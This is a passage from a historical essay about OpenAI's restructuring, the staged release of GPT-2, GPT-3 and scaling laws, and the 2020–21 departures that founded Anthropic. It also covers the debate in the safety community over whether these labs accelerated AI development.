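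In exchange, the nonprofit received ordinary shares, which give it part of any gain. Under the old rules, it was entitled to whatever remained after investors had received their maximum, which might have been nothing for years. If OpenAI's value levels off, the nonprofit may have made a good trade. But OpenAI had designed the cap for the case where it builds AGI and becomes worth many trillions. In that case, the old arrangement would have sent most of the excess to the nonprofit, and now most of it will go to other shareholders.

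Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement moved the decision about whether OpenAI had reached AGI from OpenAI's board to an independent panel. The two companies removed the AGI clause from their deal in April 2026.

Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. He sought up to $134 billion. Questioned by Microsoft's lawyer at the 2026 trial, Nadella said Musk had not contacted him to object to the 2019 deal or to either of two later ones. The suit failed in May because Musk had filed it too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

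## GPT-2, GPT-3 and whether OpenAI was adding to the risk, 2019–2020

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and refused to release the full version because people might misuse it. Many machine-learning researchers thought the decision was pointless or a stunt, while people in the existential-risk community mostly approved of it. They criticized OpenAI more in 2020, after GPT-3. OpenAI withheld that model too, but it had published strong evidence that anyone with enough money could get similar results by making existing models bigger.

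### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, and in the process of training it had also learned to translate and summarise a little. OpenAI described these results in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) on 14 February and released a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

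OpenAI listed misleading news, impersonation, spam, phishing and abusive posts as dangers, all produced cheaply and in bulk, but did not mention extinction. It quoted its Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and called the decision an experiment, saying it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

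In May OpenAI replaced the refusal with a "staged release", publishing a larger version every few months and giving selected partners early access to the biggest ones.

| 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 345 million | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million | about half |
| November | 1.5 billion | all of it |

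The partners tested some of the feared uses. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on text from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and produced usable propaganda.

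On 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. One reason was that the last increase in size made the model's text only slightly more credible. Cornell's readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know about every threat.

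Machine-written text remained hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred was machine-written, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work.

The lack of observed misuse suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, though people who misuse a text generator have good reason to hide it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, looked back somewhat ruefully in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), describing the GPT-2 team as "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims about safety and policy. He compared forecasting AI to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing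 badly wrong, in a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). By 2024, Willison noted, training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20.

### Publicity or practice

Researchers mocked and criticized the decision at once. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also generate fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies, according to The Next Web. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought it would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious users.

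Zachary Lipton, a researcher, made the most careful version of the publicity complaint in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He thought GPT-2 was good work, but of a kind that dozens of equally strong groups might produce within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. He accepted that OpenAI's staff might be worried, but accused OpenAI of habitually using its blog to promote immature work, often by playing up its importance for safety. A commenter replied that OpenAI had already conceded that others would reproduce the model, and only wanted time for a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

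KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes a related theory that OpenAI withheld the model to get sensational news stories, which would make its safety work seem more valuable. This is a version of the endorsement charge, close to what people later called safetywashing. In 2019 it came largely from researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Machine-learning researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University called the policy a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. The magazine The Gradient published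 both sides. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision as the only sustainable way to do AI research, while *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* predicted that people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop.

Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar release policies for their own models. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's head, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was not much use for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Clark also defended it as a precedent, saying that if the field ever built AGI, it would need past examples of how to handle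 dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating some.

The existential-risk community found this argument most persuasive, as the case of Connor Leahy shows. Leahy (2019), then a student, announced on 6 June that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July. He had used free computing time from Google and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own. He explained his reasons in about 11,000 words and invited people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with Clark and two of OpenAI's researchers did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then convinced him that the issue was larger than GPT-2. Someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, Shlegeris argued, and by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the model.

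Most who discussed this on LessWrong were pleased, but one commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. Another called the gesture purely symbolic, because the copy had turned out to be worse than the small version OpenAI had already released, and asked whether it was good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models. Anandkumar had made much the same objection.

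Many people in both communities doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, so the two overlapped more than the contrast between "publicity" and "practice" suggests. Those who expected a later model to be dangerous had more reason to practice on a harmless one.

The GPT-2 release also showed how fragile such a norm is. Shevlane argues in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that a staged release depends on coordination. By August 2019 OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. If six groups each have a one in five chance of publishing, the odds are about three in four that at least one will. By the end of that month Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had published an open version. He argued that OpenAI's secrecy hindered research on detecting fake text more than it hindered copying. Leahy's restraint did not last either. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a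 volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

### What OpenAI published anyway

OpenAI withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model but disclosed its approach. In the February 2019 announcement, it described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. It expected further improvement from more data and computing power. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the model, Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters.

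Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was surprised that a single tenfold increase had achieved so much. He took it as considerable support for the idea that enough computing power and varied data could produce generally capable AI. Keeping the model secret did nothing to stop anyone at a rival laboratory from drawing the same conclusion.

OpenAI had also written that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. It seems to have meant this as a reason to leave the research alone, but someone who thought AGI was coming too soon would have welcomed the slowdown.

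In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the lesson much more precise in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. When they used a computing budget *C* efficiently, the loss *L* followed a simple rule:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, and a thousand times the power cuts it by 29%. The gains were very regular over an enormous range of budgets, though they look small for the money. A company could train some cheap models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. It could not use the rule to predict which abilities a lower loss would bring.

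OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer popular with rationalists, argued that most researchers were ignoring what this implied, and that only OpenAI believed in scaling enough to put large resources into it. If Branwen was right, the paper was especially risky to publish, because it gave rivals a reason to start scaling too.

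OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters. In June it began offering access through a paid interface, which let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. This let OpenAI cut off abusers, which it could not do once someone had downloaded a model, and the fees would help pay for its research. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model, while other customers kept using the interface.

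This arrangement dealt fairly well with Scott Alexander's 2015 objection that openness would put powerful AI in the hands of careless people, since his hypothetical Dr. Amoral could not download GPT-3 and run it. But Microsoft, which had feared falling behind Google, now had the model, and Google could read the paper. Critics now complained that OpenAI had shown the whole industry what to invest in. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to keep its results secret as well as withhold the model, or not do the work at all, and selling a product made both less likely.

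### The question of August 2020

On 11 August 2020 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi posted *Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?* on LessWrong (Shimi 2020). Friends had been asking him this question, usually after talking about GPT-3, and he had not seen it discussed. Shimi gave arguments on both sides. The case for yes was that OpenAI did far more capabilities research than safety research, and that its results would draw people into capabilities work "out of wonder or out of fear of unemployment". The case for no was that OpenAI had an excellent safety team, restricted access to its models, and might push people into safety work by showing what AI could do.

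Commenters also objected to the wording of the question. One read it as "Is everyone at OpenAI a moral monster?", and after talking to Shah, Shimi changed it to "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?" Someone else thought the new version was worse, because OpenAI's leaders might knowingly accept some extra risk from speeding up AGI if they expected the overall effect to be good. If they were wrong, the harm would not be quite unintentional. Shimi wanted to ask only about consequences, whereas the people who called GPT-2's release a stunt had been asking mainly about motives.

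Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, gave the longest answer. He had worked at MIRI and knew people at OpenAI. He first asked what OpenAI should be compared with, then described three obstacles to answering in public.

People who think OpenAI is dangerous also want to make it safer, so they may say what they think will persuade rather than what they believe. The best-informed people are close to OpenAI and have reasons to be careful about what they say. Vaniver noted that it is easy to name three OpenAI researchers who are lowering the risk but very hard to name three who are raising it.

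Prediction is difficult too, because bad things can have good effects. Suppose that OpenAI was founded in response to DeepMind, and that OpenAI eventually builds a beneficial AGI where DeepMind would have failed to. DeepMind's total effect would then have been good despite its harmful direct effect, because OpenAI would not have existed without it.

Vaniver preferred to judge OpenAI's many activities separately. For example, he thought that giving everyone access to AI was a bad idea, but that OpenAI had already moved away from it. He considered this an improvement, though it meant the "Open" in the company's name no longer fitted.

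Vaniver thought OpenAI mainly influenced the people it hired, in three ways. It gave them resources, such as computing power. It could redirect researchers who liked technical problems and didn't much care which ones, or who wouldn't mind if a manager delayed a release. And its workplace culture could change their opinions, because many researchers pick up their views on the politics of AI from the people they eat lunch with. Shimi saw how this last effect could be good, but wanted to know how many of OpenAI's staff heard about safety. He also thought a student dazzled by GPT-3 might go into capabilities work without thinking much about safety.

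Vaniver reached no overall verdict, but he concluded that people who take safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, especially on teams concerned with existential risk. The reasoning resembles Jaan Tallinn's case for investing in DeepMind, applied to jobs instead of money. Someone will take the position, so it is better if that person cares about safety. The argument is weaker for capabilities jobs, because a careful and highly skilled person may speed up AI development more than a careless person in the same job would have.

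Ben Pace, another respondent, was more worried. He thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's, which in some possible worlds would bring it sooner. But he was impressed by its release practices and profit cap, which he saw as acting against its short-term interest, and grateful for its support of researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. He said his view could easily change.

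Others thought faster progress now might make later progress safer. A respondent, SoerenMind, argued that if laboratories spent as much as they could on computing power now, there would be fewer surprises later. If nobody scaled up until computers were far cheaper, one project might make the whole jump at once, which would look a lot like a hard takeoff. Another commenter compared the unused potential of existing methods to uranium lying around, which OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities. One objection is that nobody knew at what point this would become dangerous, and someone asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI during the speed-up.

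### Dr. Light, Dr. Wily and the missing baseline

Vaniver first argued that the word "increasing" needs a baseline. He used MIRI as an example. Whether MIRI reduces risk might depend on whether it is compared with a world where all its employees vanish, where they find other jobs, where another organisation absorbs MIRI, or where MIRI survives with no mission.

Shimi compared the real world with one in which OpenAI does not exist but its researchers are still at work. He thought that world might be better if scaling was dangerous and most of OpenAI's safety team could find funding elsewhere, or worse if somebody less careful would have pursued scaling anyway.

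Vaniver used two characters from the *Mega Man* video games to show how resources matter. Dr. Light's research makes the world safer, Dr. Wily's makes it more dangerous, and each does more of it with more computing power. Vaniver added that if OpenAI made the seemingly obvious choice not to hire Wily, he might go elsewhere and get at least as much computing power.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the verdict. Suppose a year of Wily's work at OpenAI brings AGI three weeks closer.

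| What Wily does if OpenAI doesn't exist | Weeks closer without OpenAI | Weeks closer with OpenAI | Effect of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI research | 0 | 3 | AGI comes 3 weeks sooner |
| Joins a richer laboratory | 4 | 3 | AGI comes 1 week later |

The first row's baseline removes both OpenAI and Wily from the field, so hiring him was harmful. The second row uses Shimi's baseline, under which hiring him to do the same work delayed AGI. Shimi's baseline doesn't always give this result. If Wily would otherwise have gone to a university with few computers and brought AGI one week closer, hiring him brought it another two weeks closer.

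Dr. Light's case is the reverse. OpenAI gets credit for all her safety research if she would otherwise have left the field, but for very little if she would have done nearly the same work at MIRI.

David Manheim, replying to Vaniver, considered what would happen if OpenAI hired Light instead of Wily, as many critics would have liked. Light might have done much the same research without OpenAI, with slightly less money, while Wily would take his talents to a rival. OpenAI would look more responsible but fall behind in the race. Whether that is bad depends on whether OpenAI is more careful than whoever gets ahead, a question Christiano and Ben Hoffman had disagreed about in 2017.

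The table leaves out everyone who never worked at OpenAI. Hiring Wily might slow AGI slightly by keeping him away from a richer laboratory, but still speed it up overall if his results at OpenAI persuade ten other companies to copy them. After GPT-3, this influence on other companies was probably the largest effect to estimate.

### Did GPT-3 speed up rivals?

Shimi asked Pace whether anyone would have shown so soon that scaling works if OpenAI had not existed, and suggested that the question might change his mind. One commenter in the thread thought that probably no one would have. The commenter argued that companies had been able to use large neural networks for years before any bothered to, and that the same might have happened with language models. Eighty-six days after the GPT-3 paper, the commenter knew of no comparable model even as large as Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced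 in February.

The sizes of earlier models allow a crude estimate of how far ahead GPT-3 was. Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion around February 2021, nine months after OpenAI. If the trend starts with Nvidia's model of August 2019 instead, size was doubling every six months, and the date would be about October 2021. Neither trend shows how fast models would have grown without OpenAI, because both start with GPT-2 or later.

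Rivals quickly followed GPT-3 with large models of their own. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models with around 200 billion parameters in spring 2021. The timing alone can't show that GPT-3 caused this, since large companies were already competing over language models.

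A mistake that OpenAI shared with its rivals is better evidence of its influence. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing power for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that this was wrong, and that Gopher and other recent models were much too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. With about as much computing power as Gopher had needed, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text, and it did better. Laboratories that had worked out scaling for themselves might not all have erred in the same direction, so OpenAI's papers probably did influence how its rivals spent their money.

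That makes it likely that OpenAI led other companies to build very large language models sooner, perhaps by several months. The effect on when AGI arrives is much less clear. A lab that starts a year early may stay a year ahead of where it would have been, or it may run out of chips and data sooner and have to wait for more.

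## The departures from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

Seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, many of the people who had built it began to leave. Most of them went to Anthropic, a new company that aimed to make large AI models safer and planned to build its own to study them. The existential-risk community had been arguing about OpenAI since the week of its launch, but in 2021 hardly anyone publicly asked whether Anthropic was a good idea.

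### Who left and where they went

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with them, Amodei told the staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI, and neither mentioned a disagreement.

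Readers of a LessWrong thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, worked out who else had gone from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. When Anthropic launched in May 2021, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted the two Amodeis and at least nine others. These are some of the people who left OpenAI that winter:

| Who left | Work at OpenAI | Next employer |
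|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led research, including GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown, Ben Mann | First two authors of the GPT-3 paper | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan | Co-authors of the scaling laws paper | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Anthropic |
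| Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | Alignment Research Center |

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he at first worked alone on theory. He did not join Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, credits him with leading OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021.

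People disagree about how much of OpenAI's safety staff went to Anthropic. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviews AI safety charities every year, wrote in December 2021 that most of the safety team had left, and that most of those who left had gone to found Anthropic. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, counted only the main alignment group, excluding interpretability. He said it had seven members at the time of the split, of whom four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. A critic replied that this was literally true but misleading, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked in engineering and other jobs.

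Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic took a large share of the people who cared about safety, but many of them had spent their time making models more powerful. Four of its founders had co-written the scaling laws paper.

### The launch and the money

Anthropic introduced itself on 28 May 2021 as "an AI safety and research company" and announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic 2021). Dario Amodei was chief executive and Daniela Amodei was president. Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss organisation that helps fund research on long-term risks; James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

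This was a lot of money by the community's standards. Larks's estimates imply that three of its biggest funders, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, together gave about $86 million to AI-related work in 2021. Anthropic raised nearly one and a half times that amount in one round.

Investors hope to get their money back, though, and Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If Anthropic did well, alignment research might end up with more money than it would have had otherwise. The charge that Anthropic diverted resources is therefore weaker for money than for researchers, who couldn't work there and elsewhere at the same time.

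### Why they left

Waters and Kruppa (2021) gave a less friendly account in the Financial Times on the day of the launch. Their article, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, reported that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft. A later company profile by Contrary Research says many people at OpenAI, including Clark and Olah, feared "industrial capture".

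In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal documents. The documents included more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had kept while working there, according to Tech Brew. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage describing a ranked list of safety demands that Amodei gave Altman during the Microsoft negotiations. The top demand was that OpenAI keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Altman agreed, but in June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that it now gave Microsoft the power to block any merger.

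This is presumably the same veto as the one in OpenAI's internal memo of that month. Amodei seems to have understood at once how it affected the promise, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew the veto existed. The notes come from one side of a bitter dispute, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he wrote them years before he had that company to defend.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such. He said the argument had been about how to do these things. The dates partly support him. He stayed for another eighteen months after finding the veto and spent much of that time on GPT-3, so the veto can't have been his whole reason for leaving.

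Another former OpenAI researcher wrote in 2022 that safety-minded staff had objected to decisions that sped up AI, and that this was related to many of the departures.

None of these accounts says that Anthropic's founders had turned against building larger models. In Karen Hao's later account, Amodei had pushed OpenAI to scale up quickly because he thought whoever got ahead would have time to make the strongest models safe before releasing them, and he was unhappy when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a product so soon. The quarrel was largely about who could be trusted with powerful models. Readers could not have learned this from OpenAI's friendly announcement, and someone who heard only that the safety people had left might well have expected them to do less capabilities research elsewhere.

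### Anthropic's argument

In its launch statement, Anthropic said it wanted advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. It would concentrate on research at first, especially on making large models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback. The statement does not mention extinction or a race.

Anthropic argued more fully in March 2023 that safety researchers need models near the frontier, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models and some safety techniques may work only on them. It also argued that a careful company among the leaders can show that precautions are practical and put pressure on the others to adopt them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

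GPT-3 had already given some support to the claim about research, because studying how it learned from examples in its prompt required a large model. But this is an argument for having access to large models, which somebody else could build. Olah's kind of research required looking inside GPT-3, which OpenAI's paid interface did not allow, but he could have done that by staying at the company. Larks raised this point in 2021, asking why the people who left couldn't have done the safety work they wanted to do there. If Amodei no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to use the results well, that would be an answer, but Anthropic's founders weren't giving it publicly in 2021.

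The claim about influence depends more on what rivals do, since they can copy either a careful company's precautions or whatever made its models better. Precautions usually cost money and better models bring in customers, so Anthropic needs some other pressure, such as embarrassment or regulation, to get rivals to adopt its precautions.

Anthropic's distance from the front also matters, because in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team just behind the leader does the most harm. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong thread from 2023, had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, so that it didn't speed up the race. This compromise works only if the leader believes that Anthropic won't try to overtake, and a private intention can't give the leader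 that assurance.

Commercial pressure was mild at first, because most of the named investors were worried about AI themselves. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led a second, larger round, when Anthropic had around 40 staff. According to Tallinn, Bankman-Fried bought $500 million of non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a few months later Google invested $300 million. On the EA Forum thread *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, someone asked why a profit-making company would do that. Anthropic had gone from relying on friendly donors to being one of OpenAI's main competitors in under two years because large models are very expensive, which was also why OpenAI had turned to Microsoft.

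Finally, the argument depends on Anthropic being able to hold back when it matters. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an EA Forum post about a model that Anthropic released in 2024, Amodei had given Moskovitz the impression that the company was committed to a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees have since said that this was roughly the company's priority for a while but never a commitment. Critics also say that Anthropic has weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the conditions it set itself in 2023 for developing stronger models, as those conditions became burdensome.

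However, there is evidence that Anthropic can hold back a release even when that means giving up sales. FT中文网's *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* reports that in 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a limited group of trusted partners because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Holding back a release is easier than holding back development, though, and a company that builds a model but keeps it from the public still shows its rivals that such a model is possible.

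### Bad news about OpenAI

In the winter of 2020–21 people on LessWrong mostly discussed what the departures said about OpenAI. One reader of the December thread, having learned that Olah and Clark were going too, now thought it more likely that OpenAI was making AI riskier. This reader's biggest uncertainty was what Christiano and his team would do. When Christiano's exit became public, the reader wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI and whether it would have any effect on the company's work towards AGI. Someone replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead the alignment team. (Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024.)

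This was a reasonable conclusion. In the debate of August 2020, OpenAI's defenders had relied heavily on the quality of its safety researchers and their influence over colleagues. If they did have that influence, OpenAI lost the departing researchers' influence as well as their work. The people who left also knew far more than outsiders about how OpenAI made decisions. By October 2021, critics were using their departure as an argument against the company.

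However, the same people had now created another laboratory. The charge that a new lab speeds up the race applies to Anthropic as much as it did to OpenAI, but Anthropic's founders were already working at the frontier. At least at first, they were dividing one strong team into two rather than adding new talent to the field.

In the race model, the effect of this depends on which team they divide. Suppose that OpenAI has a capability of 0.6, and that the split leaves it with 0.55 and gives Anthropic 0.5. Take the most hostile case, where each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and everyone knows everyone's capability:

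| Starting position | Lead before the split | Chance of disaster | Lead after the split | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leads, DeepMind has 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| DeepMind leads with 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Splitting the leading team makes the race closer and more dangerous, while splitting a team that is behind slightly increases the leader's advantage. OpenAI had the best public language model at the end of 2020, so the top row seems to fit better, although DeepMind was secretly training a larger model that December. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the new money Anthropic raised, which would have made it stronger over time. They also don't account for Anthropic being more careful than the others, which would be its founders' first objection.

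A supporter of Anthropic could accept the top row and still approve of the split. If OpenAI's leaders were going to ignore safety staff, those staff would have made OpenAI faster but no safer by staying. Whether founding Anthropic was a good decision therefore depends partly on how much influence its founders would have had if they had stayed. Amodei's experience with the Microsoft deal suggests they would have had less than they wanted.

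### Welcome, and very little doubt

People in the community who wrote about Anthropic in 2021 were mostly friendly. Larks called it a highly safety-aligned firm, thought it could be a good place to work, and doubted it would want donations. In August the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a long interview with Olah. One researcher who joined Anthropic that year later recalled thinking it was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well.

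The clearest written doubt from 2021, also in Larks's review, is mild. Officially, the departures were unrelated to one another and had nothing to do with problems at OpenAI. Larks thought the reasons people gave for leaving didn't fully make sense, and noticed that OpenAI had apparently had no replacements ready. Here Larks questioned what the founders said about OpenAI but did not ask whether Anthropic would speed up the race. In the same review, Larks still called OpenAI an excellent place to apply for a job.

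The accusation that Anthropic was contributing to an AI race became common only in 2023, when the company released its chatbot, Claude. One EA Forum commenter thought deploying Claude would only worsen the arms race. The LessWrong commenter who had heard about the "front of the pack" strategy was scared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two supposedly safety-minded companies, were speeding up AI by racing each other. A commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* thought many newer people in AI safety trusted Anthropic by default because of its links to effective altruism.

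Some people had doubts in 2021 and kept them private. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was good for safety, or that he thought its leaders would be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several rationalists and effective altruists to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered whether it wanted them to hold it to account, but investors like him would have had no votes, because a separate investment vehicle would have held the shares and its manager would have voted on everyone's behalf.

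As far as Dai can recall, he first wrote about this publicly in 2023. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views from a private document Amodei wrote about his ideas on scaling, and it seemed rude to discuss it in public. In 2019 Dai had asked on LessWrong why so much of the community's discussion was happening in private Google documents, and Amodei's document was one of the main reasons he asked.

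Tallinn also hesitated, because investing risked signalling approval. He discussed it in a call with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time of the investment, then went ahead. He has since argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have used ordinary venture capital from the start. He also does not think it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined.

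Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. A LessWrong writer who disagreed with this kind of argument thought the early investors still mattered, because most of Anthropic's early staff had joined a company that safety people seemed to endorse. Tallinn accepts that pointing to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, but says this is unclear. Ben Hoffman made the same charge about endorsement in 2017, against Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. It fits Anthropic better, because OpenAI needed the $30 million, whereas Anthropic could apparently have raised its money from others and preferred these investors.

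### Why so few people objected

One explanation is that Anthropic's announcement was vaguer than OpenAI's and gave critics less to attack. Anthropic also had no product in 2021, and its first paper came out on 1 December. But Scott Alexander had attacked OpenAI six days after its launch, before it had published any research, using a parable about atomic bombs to criticise its promise to share powerful AI with everybody.

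Many people also seem to have hoped that Anthropic would study large models without trying to build the best ones. OpenAI encouraged this hope by describing the new project in its announcement as more about research than products, and Moskovitz evidently believed something similar despite being an investor. If Anthropic had stayed behind the frontier, the charge that it was racing would have been much weaker. Several of the founders had just finished building GPT-3, which gave some reason to expect otherwise, but readers who thought of them mainly as safety researchers may have given this little weight.

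Friendships and money must have made criticism more awkward. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. Tallinn was the largest donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2021 gave $1.9 million to the organisation that runs LessWrong. Larks observed that nearly everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had received its money or might want to. Larks also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest over every organisation in the review, because by then there were too many conflicts to list and some were confidential.

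These ties don't prove that anyone kept quiet to get or keep a grant. Tallinn himself later accused Anthropic of racing, so he would hardly have punished someone else for saying so, though a grantee in 2021 couldn't have known that. Former OpenAI staff had a more concrete reason to say little. One commenter pointed out in 2022 that many had signed non-disparagement agreements, so the best-informed people were often missing from public arguments about the company.

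Private discussion is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since Dai and Tallinn have both described what they thought and whom they told. Keeping doubts private also left outsiders less informed, which friendliness alone would not have done. An engineer deciding in 2021 whether to work for Anthropic could see that Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested, but not that Dai had refused or that Tallinn had hesitated. MIRI's warm welcome to OpenAI in 2015 had similarly hidden Soares's pessimism.

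### From newcomer to front-runner

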